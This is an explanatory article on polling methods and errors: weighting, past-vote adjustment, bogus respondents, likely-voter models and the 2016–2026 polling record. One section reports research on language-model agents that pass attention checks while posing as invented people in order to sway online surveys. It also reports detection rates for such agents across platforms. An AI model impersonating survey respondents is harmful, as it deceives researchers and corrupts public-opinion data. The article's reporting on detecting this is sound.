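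Some of Trump's supporters may have answered the survey without admitting whom they preferred. Chooi tested this by counting the 2,999 people, out of 50,396 asked, who said "I'm not sure" as Trump supporters. Trump's share was still too low in every state. This makes it more likely that the missing Trump voters were not in the sample, though the test does not cover people who hid their choice by naming another candidate.

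More interviews help very little. Wyoming's 88 interviews were worth up to 17 random ones, and the 4,222 in Texas were worth up to 19. To match the accuracy of 1,000 random interviews in Pennsylvania, the survey would have needed about 130,000 people there, more than twice its national total. Yet the published margin of error shrinks with every extra interview, whether or not the result is near the truth, so Meng warned that larger datasets can make people more confident in wrong results.

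#### The vaccine surveys

Researchers could check large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against an official count, which is rarely possible for subjects other than elections. Valerie Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The largest, which recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 responses a week was close to the official figure.

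Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 responses to the Facebook survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. Unlike Chooi's figures, these results are for weighted data. The Facebook survey was not weighted for education or race, which may explain some of its error. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey for both and was almost as far off, so its respondents must have differed from their neighbours in ways the weights did not cover. Ipsos recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses and supplied internet access to people who lacked it.

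### How weighting works

Pollsters can correct for some of the missing people by giving more weight to respondents who resemble them. Weighting by one characteristic takes a single division, as in the earlier example of graduates. Real polls use many characteristics, and the pollster often knows how many people have each one but not how many have each combination. Suppose 35% of adults are graduates and half are under 50, and a poll of 100 people finds the following support for a policy.

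| Group | Interviews | Support | Final weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 50 | 20 | 60% | 1 | 20 |
| Graduates 50 and over | 30 | 70% | 0.5 | 15 |
| Non-graduates under 50 | 15 | 30% | 2 | 30 |
| Non-graduates 50 and over | 35 | 40% | 1 | 35 |

The pollster reaches the final weights by adjusting one characteristic at a time.

1. Half the sample are graduates, so the weights for education are again 0.7 for graduates and 1.3 for everyone else. Education now matches the population, but people under 50 make up only 33.5% of the weighted sample.
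2. The pollster multiplies the weights of people under 50 by 1.49 (50 divided by 33.5) and those of older people by 0.75 (50 divided by 66.5). Age now matches, but graduates have risen to 36.7%.
3. The pollster repeats both adjustments until education and age match together.

Statisticians call this procedure raking. In the example, it lowers estimated support from 51.5% to 45.5%, mainly because older graduates, the policy's strongest supporters, were twice as common in the sample as in the population.

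To measure the precision lost through weighting, statisticians often estimate how many equally weighted interviews the sample is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For these weights it is 100² / 122.5, or about 82.

#### The assumption behind the weights

Weighting removes the bias only if the people who answer in each group have the same opinions, on average, as those who don't. Suppose that only 20% of all non-graduates under 50 support the policy, compared with 30% of those who answered. True support is then 42.5%, and the weighted result is three points too high. Weighting makes this error bigger because the pollster counts each of the 15 extra supporters twice. Without weights, they would have raised the total by 1.5 points.

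Pollsters can check whether a sample has the right number of young non-graduates, but they have to assume that the ones who answer are typical. Chooi cites a calculation by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski that, without this assumption, a poll with a published margin of error of about 3 points would have one of about 49. If 7.4% of people respond and 33% of them approve of the president, those who approve are 2.4% of everyone the pollster tried to reach. The other 92.6% might all disapprove or all approve, so approval could be anywhere from 2.4% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, because election polls would miss by far more than they do if the missing people were so different. But much of a poll's apparent precision still comes from an assumption about people who never answered.

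#### One set of interviews, different leaders

Reasonable pollsters also disagree about how to weight responses. In September 2016 the *New York Times* gave four pollsters or polling teams the raw data from its interviews with 867 likely voters in Florida. Three had Hillary Clinton ahead, by four, three and one points, and the other had Donald Trump ahead by one. The newspaper's own analysis had Clinton ahead by one.

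All five results came from the same people and the same answers, so sampling error can't explain the five-point range. The analysts made different choices about what the electorate would look like and who would vote. Some relied on what people said they planned to do, while others used records of past voting. They also differed in whether they took population figures from the census or the voter register, and in whether they used ordinary weights or a statistical model. A reader who saw only one of the results couldn't have known that the leader depended on these choices.

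Morris, in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, tried something similar with his own polls from May to July 2026. Democrats led the vote for Congress by 7.1 points among registered voters in those polls. Like many pollsters, his firm, Verasight, weighted the sample to match an estimate of how many people are Democrats, Republicans and independents. Using Pew's newer estimate raised the lead to 7.9 points.

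Many independents lean towards one party, and pollsters can count them with that party or as independents. With the same answers, counting them with the parties made the lead 8.7 points, and treating them as separate groups made it 9.2. Morris's full range of two points is smaller than the range in Florida, partly because he varied only one choice. He judged the whole range to be within the poll's margin of error, but a choice of weights, unlike chance, moves every poll that uses it in the same direction.

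### Matching the last election

People who answer polls differ from those who don't in many ways that age, race and education don't capture. When Morris weighted the 2024 Cooperative Election Study to demographic figures alone, he estimated Trump's share of the vote for the two main candidates at 43.2%, but Trump actually got 50.7%. Adding a target for party support raised the estimate to between 48.4% and 50%, depending on how Morris treated independents who lean towards a party. The same adjustment worked less well for 2020, raising the estimate from 41.9% to just over 45%, when Trump's actual share was 47.7%.

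Party support is an awkward target, though, because it changes over time and the best figures for it come from another survey, with its own sampling error and nonresponse. Past-vote weighting instead uses the result of the last election, an official count that does not change. It weights the sample so that respondents' votes in that election match the result.

Suppose the last election was a tie, and a sample of 100 voters contains 55 who voted for the Democrat and 45 who voted for the Republican. The pollster counts each of the 55 as 0.91 of a person (50 divided by 55) and each of the 45 as 1.11 (50 divided by 45), so that each side counts as 50. If a tenth of those who voted Republican last time now back the Democrats, the weighted poll will still show the switch.

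In Morris's polls, past-vote weighting partly offset the effect of the new targets for party support. When he removed it and used the newer party figures, the Democrats led by 10 points instead of 7.9. But people in that sample reported having voted for Kamala Harris over Trump by about two points in 2024, when Trump had won the popular vote.

#### Why Pew adopted it

Many pollsters used to avoid past-vote weighting, which earlier research had found could make polls less accurate. Pew started using it in June 2025, in addition to weighting by party support. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that polls, including Pew's own, had again underestimated support for Trump in 2024 even after weighting by party. Research in May 2025 had also found that past-vote weighting usually improved accuracy or at least did no harm.

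Pew mainly argues that nonresponse itself has changed. Before 2016, there was no evidence that polls consistently had too few supporters of Republican presidential candidates, so a fixed correction would have helped in some years and hurt in others. But polls had too few in all three presidential elections from 2016 to 2024. Chooi's results support this argument. Correcting the raw 2024 data with the correlation Meng found for 2016 reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's state results from 13 points to 5.

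The effect on Pew's results was small. Of 184 estimates from two surveys in 2025, 182 moved by one point or less. Approval of suspending asylum applications, for example, rose from 38% to 39%. Pew had already weighted by party, and it drops Democratic graduates from its panel faster than other members because they are the most likely to keep answering. A pollster that takes neither step could see a much larger change.

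#### How it can fail

The method relies on people reporting their past votes correctly, and some prefer to say they backed the winner even when they didn't. Suppose the winner of the tied election above got in by a handful of votes, and a balanced sample has 50 voters for each side. If five of the loser's voters now say they chose the winner, the pollster sees 55 votes for the winner and 45 for the loser, and weights each group to count as 50, as before. The loser's 45 honest voters then count as 50 people and the other five as about 4.5, so together they make up 54.5% of the weighted sample. If everyone would vote the same way again, the poll will show the losing side nine points ahead in a tied race.

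People can also misreport in the other direction. If voters who regret choosing a president say they stayed at home, the pollster will give extra weight to those who still admit voting for the president. Those voters are probably more loyal, so the poll will overstate the president's support.

Pew reduces the problem by asking most panel members immediately after the election how they voted, and by checking official records to see who turned out. Its yearly reference survey has to rely on respondents' memory. Pew also argues that people find it easier to admit to backing a loser, or to not voting, when they answer on a screen without an interviewer.

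Even if people remember their past votes accurately, weighting by those votes can mislead when a different set of people votes next time. Suppose that after a tied election, 80% of one party's voters turn out again but only 70% of the other's. The first party's past voters would make up 53.3% of returning voters. A pollster who weights the expected voters to match the old tie would erase a real lead of almost seven points. It is safer to weight everyone who voted last time to match the old result, then use a likely-voter model to estimate who will vote again. That still leaves people with no past vote to match, such as those who were too young to vote last time.

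Pollsters can also keep using a correction after the problem it addresses has gone. Pew says it may drop past-vote weighting if polling errors become small and random again. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that polls before the midterms understated the Democrats' advantage, though this alone does not show that the weights caused the error.

### Answers that come from no person

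Weighting corrects for people missing from a sample. Some online polls also include answers from people who lie about who they are, or from bots.

#### Bogus respondents

Opt-in polls recruit volunteers through advertising, email lists and websites, usually for a small reward. They are much cheaper than random samples, and some have predicted elections well. But they attract people who click through surveys for the money without reading the questions, and who may lie about themselves to qualify.

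Just after the 2024 election, Pew asked 11,114 respondents to an opt-in survey four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one question.

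These errors do not cancel out, because bogus respondents tend to say yes. The errors are largest in estimates of rare opinions and behaviour. If 5% of respondents say yes to everything, something true of 1% of people will appear to be true of about 6%. For something true of half the population, the same respondents would raise the result by only 2.5 points. Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, which distorts the results for those groups most. Weighting can make matters worse if the pollster gives young people extra weight and many of those who claim to be young are bogus respondents.

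Mercer compared three ways of removing dishonest respondents. Before any screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this to 1%, and an automated screening service reduced it to 2%. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a list of voters raised it to 12%. About half of respondents had refused to give their details, and they were more honest on average than those who agreed.

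All three methods made the survey's estimate of the 2024 vote slightly worse. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had hidden part of the shortage of real Trump voters. A poll can therefore be nearly right because two errors happen to offset each other.

Random-sample panels largely avoid bogus respondents because nobody can volunteer for them. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* describes a hypothetical case in which a fraudster could make $30,000 a month from opt-in polls but only $22 from a random-sample panel.

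Occasionally a poll has no respondents at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a website made up three polls, on races in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada, as a "social experiment". Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, had posted approvingly about one that put her ahead.

#### Language models that take surveys

Software can now answer a survey as convincingly as a careful person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that a program based on a language model had passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks while keeping its answers consistent with an invented identity. He warned that someone could use such a program to change a poll's result. His abstract appears in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

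This showed that the threat was possible but did not measure how common it was. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated their case and mixed up different risks. Rothschild's group includes an employee of Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and someone who has advised it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people failed, and 2.4% did. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Chance could explain the difference between Prolific's rate and the in-person rate. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and some of those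 who failed may have been people pasting in answers.

The suspect responses affected the results. Respondents on the Mechanical Turk service were much more tolerant of using AI to complete surveys than the people tested in person. Once Zhang and colleagues removed those who had failed the tests, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

One program did avoid detection, but its designer knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 per survey to run when the survey paid $1. That loss would deter anyone seeking the reward, but not someone willing to pay to distort a poll. As with bogus respondents, the risk is greatest where anyone can sign up. *Public opinion trends in American society*, an article on long-running academic surveys, notes that the risk almost disappears in face-to-face interviews.

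#### Simulated samples

Some companies now openly use simulated respondents. They give a language model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. The results look like those of an ordinary poll but require no interviews.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in 2023. They gave a language model descriptions of thousands of participants in American election surveys from 2012 to 2020 and asked it how each had voted. Its answers matched the real ones about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. But the descriptions included each person's party, which predicts most votes by itself, and the model might have learned from its training data how different groups had voted.

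Verasight avoided the second problem by testing a recent model, GPT-6 Sol, on elections that had not happened yet. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, it simulated 1,000 people in each of 14 states with Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same date. The eventual winner led in nine of the 14 simulations and in ten of the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, and 14 races are too few to be sure that such a small gap would hold in other races. The simulation also relied on real polling, because Verasight had set its mix of party supporters to match Pew's 2026 survey.

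Elections are also an easy case, since a model can draw on information about parties and past results. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports simulated results within about two points of a real poll on Trump's approval and on voting for Congress. On newer or less familiar questions, the simulated results were up to 12.8 points off. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 hardly reduced the error. Meng's equation implies this for a biased sample, since more answers from the same source repeat the same bias.

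Simulated answers are often too uniform. Researchers at Pew found that simulated respondents made some answers look almost universal and exaggerated the differences between groups (Aaron Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Both could happen if a model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a policy, such a model would report 100% and 0%, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point one.

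In the Senate test, Verasight found the opposite. The simulation got the direction of most group differences right but made them too small. This may be because Verasight asked the model for the probability of each vote instead of a single answer. Pollsters could correct a bias that always ran the same way, but this one seems to depend on the method. Aaron Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the overall errors in Pew's tests were largest for some groups that pollsters particularly need to get right, including Republicans and Black adults.

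Randomly changing the wording of the model's instructions can also alter the totals substantially, even when the question and the facts about each person stay the same. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that a newer model and extra information about respondents did not reliably improve accuracy, and one version was 11.3 points off on immigration. Real people's answers also change with the wording of a question, but readers can see that wording, whereas they usually can't see the instructions behind a simulated poll.

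Researchers have tried to do better by building a "digital twin" of each person from detailed information about them. One early study used long interviews with more than 1,000 people and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, meaning that the twins were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, such a twin gets 68% of all answers right.

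Later results were weaker. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they were modelled on across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between their answers averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the real ones. The detailed information helped to predict how people differed, but it did little to improve estimates of the population average, which is what polls are meant to measure. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on another 2026 study, which also found that twins did not yet reproduce individuals' views.

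## Why do election polls swing and miss?

Election polls often move by several points during a campaign even when few voters change sides, and the final polls for an election often miss in the same direction.

### Big swings and predictable results

During the 1988 presidential campaign, Michael Dukakis once led George Bush by 17 points in the polls but lost by 8. Walter Mondale was 4 points ahead at one stage in 1984 and lost in a landslide. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, asked how polls could vary so much when political scientists could predict the result months in advance to within a few points.

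The forecasts came from models based on facts such as the state of the economy and the parties' past support. The table gives the error in the Democrat's share of the two-party vote, using figures from Gelman and King's *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*. The political scientist Steven Rosenstone made the first two forecasts, and Gelman and King made the third.

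| Election | Error of the forecast | Average error of national polls |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 (mid-July) | 0.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 1988 (early September) | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 1992 (early September) | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |

In 1992 the polls got worse as the election approached, with an average error of 5.4 points in mid-October.

The forecasts were partly lucky. Gelman and King expected Bill Clinton to win 53.1% of the two-party vote in 1992 and gave him an 85% chance of winning. Those two numbers imply a typical error of about three points, about ten times the actual error. Gelman and King also limited their claim to contests like a presidential general election, in which both sides have plenty of money and voters have months to learn about the candidates. They did not expect such models to work for primaries, where the candidates often agree on the main issues.

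Gelman and King proposed that people who answer polls early in a campaign have not yet learned what they need to know. Most voters eventually decide on the basis of party, ideology and conditions such as the economy, but they need the campaign to learn how these apply to the candidates. By election day they have what Gelman and King called "enlightened preferences", and the result ends up near the forecast, whatever moved the polls in the summer. This fits the theory that people construct many of their answers from whatever comes to mind. Gelman and King found their explanation consistent with more than 67,000 interviews from the 1988 campaign, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

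Bush's comeback in 1988 is weak evidence that his attacks on Dukakis worked. Journalists credited the attacks because his support rose while he was making them, but forecasts made before the campaign began already had him winning.

### The swing after the first debate of 2012

Gelman and King attribute swings in the polls to people changing their answers. Polls can also swing because different people are answering, and Gelman later found that this accounted for much of a famous swing in the 2012 campaign.

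Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in mid-September. After their first debate on 3 October, which most commentators thought Obama had lost, Romney led in nine of the next 12 polls. In Pew's surveys of registered voters, Obama went from a 51–42 lead to a 46–46 tie.

In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) noticed a similar change in how Pew's respondents said they had voted four years earlier. In September, 47% recalled voting for Obama in 2008 and 32% for his opponent, John McCain. In October, the figures were 42% and 37%. Nobody's 2008 vote could have changed, so either people were remembering it differently or Pew had reached a different mix of people. Pew drew a new sample each time, so its data could not show which.

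#### The Xbox panel

To find out, Gelman and colleagues needed to interview the same people before and after the debate. They ran a daily poll on Xbox for the last 45 days of the campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Their analysis used the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. Each person had given their age, sex, race, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined.

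The sample was unrepresentative of the electorate, with 93% men and 66% people under 30. But it was so large that it still included more than 5,000 women. Gelman and colleagues corrected the imbalance with multilevel regression and post-stratification.

1. They divided voters into 6,528 types, one for every combination of sex, race, age group, education and state. One type was white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California.
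2. For each day, a statistical model estimated Obama's support within each type. Where a type had few respondents, the model relied more on similar types.
3. They combined the estimates, counting each type according to its share of voters in the 2008 exit poll.

With these adjustments, the Xbox results closely followed the ordinary polls. Obama's share of support for the two main candidates fell six points in the four days after the debate.

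Gelman and colleagues then added party, ideology and 2008 vote, which raised the number of types to 176,256. Obama's drop shrank to two to three points, and he stayed ahead throughout the campaign. More than half the apparent swing had come from Democrats becoming less willing than Republicans to take the survey. The debate could not have changed the information used for this correction, because people had provided it beforehand.

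A small change in people's willingness to answer can swing a poll. Suppose half of voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 95% of each group support their own party's candidate. If 8% of each group answer, the poll shows a tie. If the Democrats' response rate then drops to 7%, they make up 46.7% of respondents, and their candidate trails in the poll by 47% to 53% although nobody has changed their mind.

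Very few people in the panel changed sides. Gelman and colleagues compared 12,425 people's answers from the week before the debate with their answers from the week after. They estimated that 0.5% of voters moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama. In all, about 3% changed their answer, most often from Obama to "other", which included undecided voters.

#### Can one panel of gamers show this?

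The Xbox panel consisted of volunteers, and the correction assumes that people who answered on a given day resembled people of the same type who did not. A second panel provides a check. The research organisation RAND paid 3,666 people to say each week how likely they were to vote for each candidate, and about 80% responded each time, so the mix of respondents barely changed. Obama's share of two-party support never fell below 51% in that panel, while in Pew's polls it dropped from 55% to 48%.

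A more difficult objection is that people who lose interest in answering polls may also lose interest in voting. If so, the missing Democrats were a real warning for Obama, and correcting for their absence would hide it. Gelman and colleagues thought this unlikely in 2012. Democrats were again answering the Xbox poll at their earlier rate by the third debate, less than three weeks later, and their share of the electorate had stayed between 37% and 39% in every presidential election since 1984. The objection became more serious in 2026.

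The study also covers only one election, in which nearly everyone was loyal to a party. It does not show that Dukakis's 17-point lead was false in the same way.

### How likely-voter models add movement

Many people who answer election polls do not vote. Pollsters therefore use likely-voter models, which are rules or formulas for predicting whether each respondent will vote or estimating the probability that they will. In a common version, the pollster scores respondents on whether they have voted before, how closely they are following the campaign and whether they plan to vote, then keeps only the highest scorers.

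Interest in a campaign rises and falls with the news. Suppose 1,000 registered voters divide evenly between two candidates, and the pollster keeps the 600 who seem most likely to vote. After a good week for the first candidate, 330 of her supporters and 270 of her opponent's might qualify, putting her ahead by 55% to 45%. If the next week goes badly and the numbers reverse, she will be ten points behind, a 20-point change in the lead even though no voter switched candidates.

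Something like this happened in Gallup's daily polls during the 2000 campaign, according to *Likely (and unlikely) voters and the assessment of campaign dynamics* (Erikson, Panagopoulos and Wlezien, 2004). The candidates' support varied more among likely voters than among all registered voters, and much of the variation came from changes in whom Gallup counted as likely to vote. Mystery Pollster, a blog about polling, explains that the trends among likely and unlikely voters ran in opposite directions, as one would expect if a candidate's supporters were moving between the two groups. When supporters become more enthusiastic and join the likely voters, their candidate gains in that group and loses among unlikely voters.

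Gallup's 2004 polls showed George W. Bush ahead by 14 points in mid-September, behind by one after the debates, and then ahead again. Gallup's *Who Are Likely Voters and When Do They Matter?* (2008) reports a single July 2008 poll that showed Obama three points ahead among registered voters but McCain four points ahead among likely voters.

Pollsters still need likely-voter models close to an election. Gallup's final 2004 poll had John Kerry two points ahead among registered voters but George W. Bush two points ahead among likely voters, and Bush won by about 2.5 points. Pew Research Center (2011) found that likely voters were at least slightly more Republican than registered voters in 15 of its 19 autumn election surveys from 1996 to 2008. In the last five presidential elections it examined, using registered voters would have significantly overstated support for the Democrat. Erikson and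 colleagues objected mainly to using likely-voter models long before election day, when a person's interest in the campaign predicts less reliably whether they will vote.

One remedy is to keep everyone in the sample and weight each person by their chance of voting. Someone whose chance falls from 65% to 55% then counts slightly less instead of being dropped from the poll.

### How far polls miss

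Even polls taken just before an election miss by more than their margins of error suggest. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. It measured the error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote.

| Office | Typical error | Typical error from chance alone | Results within the 95% margin of error |
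|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% |
| President (state polls) | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% |

Across all the polls, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins imply. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error of about 3.5 points for a poll of 800 people. A margin that contained the result 95% of the time would have to be about 7 points (1.96 × 3.5). The margin on a candidate's lead would be twice that, about 14 points.

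Late changes of mind probably explain little of this, since polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. The errors did not favour either party over the whole period, but polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that this shared error averaged 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races.

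Pollsters share errors because most of them have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and many use similar weights and likely-voter models. If turnout surged among young people, for example, most polls would be wrong in the same way. Shared error did not grow between 1998 and 2014, although typical response rates fell from 36% to 9%. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that weighting may have dealt with the worst effects of low response rates but done little about the harder problem of predicting turnout.

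Undecided voters are another source of shared error. A candidate's 48% to 42% lead will become a tie if eight in ten of the remaining voters choose the opponent, and every poll taken before they decide will miss that shift. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) found that polls were much more biased in 2016 than in earlier presidential elections, and that the large number of undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase.

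### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging several polls reduces the errors that differ from one poll to another, but leaves the shared error in place. If b is the typical size of the shared error, s is the typical size of the separate errors and k is the number of polls, then

typical error of the average = √( b² + s²/k )

Suppose b is 2.5 points and s is 3.5. A single poll then has a typical error of √(6.25 + 12.25), or 4.3 points. An average of 20 polls has a typical error of √(6.25 + 0.61), or 2.6 points. The last column of the table shows what the error would be if the polls shared none of it.

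| Number of polls | Typical error of the average | If all error were separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |

Most of the improvement from averaging polls comes from the first five, and no number of polls can bring the error below the 2.5 points they share. Anyone who ignores this shared error will think an average of 20 polls is more than twice as accurate as it is.

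Forecasters who ignore shared error can also be far too confident when they forecast several contests. If a candidate has an 80% chance in each of three states and the errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the errors are completely shared, that chance is 20%. Real errors are in between. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the polling errors for different offices in the same state and year.

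The day before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump beat forecasts of the popular vote by only about two points, but he carried nearly all the key swing states, and polls in many of them had erred in Clinton's favour.

Shared error matters less for measuring change. If polls always understate a candidate by three points, a two-point rise in support still shows up as a two-point rise. This holds only if the error stays constant, which it did not after the first debate of 2012.

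#### Do pollsters copy each other?

Pollsters can also make their results agree by adjusting them towards other polls or by not publishing unusual ones, a practice called herding. This makes polls look more reliable than they are, because the results agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

Swing-state polls agreed unusually closely in 2024. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* found that the leads reported in each state were typically 2.3 points from that state's average, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Simple random samples of 800 people would have differed by about 3.5 points through chance alone, so it was reasonable to suspect herding.

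AAPOR tested whether pollsters were copying other polls by comparing each poll with the average of other polls from the week before its release and the week after. A copying pollster's results should have been closer to the earlier average, which was already public, than to the later one. Only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier average.

The test is less sensitive when a race hardly moves, because the two averages are then almost the same. But AAPOR also had a plausible innocent explanation, which was that more pollsters were weighting by party or past vote. This corrects a sample that happens to contain too many supporters of one side. When AAPOR applied the same weights to the raw data pollsters had shared, the results became about as close to each other as the published ones. Similar methods can still lead pollsters to make the same errors, so they may have reduced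 s in the formula above without changing b.

### The record from 2016 to 2024

Polls did well in 2024 by AAPOR's usual measure. Their average error on the lead in the final two weeks was 3.3 points across 611 results for president, Congress and governor, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State-level presidential polls were more accurate than in any presidential election since 1944. Presidential polls missed by an average of only 2.3 points in the seven swing states. The average was 4.3 points in the other states, which had fewer polls, including one in New Hampshire that missed by 25.6 points.

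That measure ignores which side the polls favoured. The next table gives the average error after misses in opposite directions cancel out. The figures up to 2024 are from AAPOR. The 2026 figure is from *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), which compared results with averages of polls from the final three weeks, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier figures.

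| Election | Average error on the lead | Party that polls understated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points | Republicans |
| 2018 | 0.1 points | Republicans |
| 2020 | 4.6 points | Republicans |
| 2022 | 0.6 points | Democrats |
| 2024 | 2.7 points | Republicans |
| 2026 | 3.5 points | Democrats |

Polls have understated each party's support about equally often since the 1930s, and in 2012 national polls understated Obama's lead by three points. But in 2016, 2020 and 2024 they understated Republican support in three presidential elections in a row, which was unusual. The midterms between them showed no such pattern. Trump was on the ballot in all three presidential elections, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was something about his supporters or a lasting change in who answers polls.

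The 2024 errors were small but mostly shared. National presidential polls missed the lead by 2.6 points on average, and nearly all of them erred towards Kamala Harris. Averaging all 60 results, so that opposite errors cancelled out, would therefore have reduced the error only to 2.5 points. In 2016, cancellation reduced the national error from 2.1 points to 1.0.

AAPOR traced part of the 2024 error to turnout. Most pollsters had expected an electorate much like the one in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump that year and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden. Polls also included too few people who had skipped the 2020 election but voted in 2024, a group that leaned Republican. Apart from turnout, polls overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters, and in Republican areas they reached too few Republicans compared with nearby Democrats.

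Past-vote weighting removed only some of the bias. In the raw samples AAPOR examined, the Democrats' lead was 8.6 points too high on average. Weighting by demographic characteristics reduced the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, although some samples lacked the information for that last step. AAPOR warned that matching a sample too closely to the previous election could delay a poll in showing a change in who was voting.

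### The 2026 miss

Polls before the midterms of November 2026 correctly pointed to a Democratic victory but understated its size. The final average from the forecasting site Silver Bulletin had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives. Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that an early projection put their actual lead at about 13 points. Morris's projection ten days after the election was 14. By these projections, the polls missed by four or five points.

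The polling miss on the 2026 House vote was larger than the average error in 2016. But across all the House, Senate and governors' races that Morris examined, 2026 had the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The typical error over that period was 2.8 points, less than a point below the 2026 error.

Polls missed by much more in some Senate races. Democrats beat their polling averages in 18 of the 22 races Morris examined, by almost ten points in Georgia and about nine in Texas and North Carolina.

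*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares final polls with the results as of 24 November. Its figures for the Ohio and Texas races show the difference between shared and separate errors.

| Democratic lead | Ohio | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| AtlasIntel | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| YouGov | 2 | 4 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 1.8 | – |
| *New York Times*/Siena | within 0.6 of the result | 7.1 |
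| **Result** | **5** | **12.1** |

In Ohio, AtlasIntel was too high and YouGov and InsiderAdvantage were too low, so the average of the three was only about a point off. In Texas, all three pollsters in the table were at least five points too low, and their average was more than six points too low. Sampling error alone does not explain the Texas miss well, since each poll included more than 1,200 likely voters.

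Across six close Senate races, pollsters' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times*/Siena polls to 7.15 for Emerson. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrat. Still, accurate polling was possible, at least in most of these states.

### What went wrong in 2026?

Pollsters have offered three main explanations. They may have reached too few of the people moving towards the Democrats. They may have reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Or they may have weighted their samples too closely to the result of the 2024 election, which Trump won.

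#### The case against nonresponse

Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys. This is evidence against the idea that Democrats were avoiding polls, which should have left too few of them in unweighted samples.

Morris tested the idea with his Verasight polls. He weighted all adults so that their 2024 votes matched the actual result, a Trump lead of 1.5 points. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5.2 points. The people who actually voted had favoured Harris by a similar margin in 2024, about five points, according to The Voter Poll, a large survey of voters. In September and October, the "definite" voters favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, near the projected result of 14.

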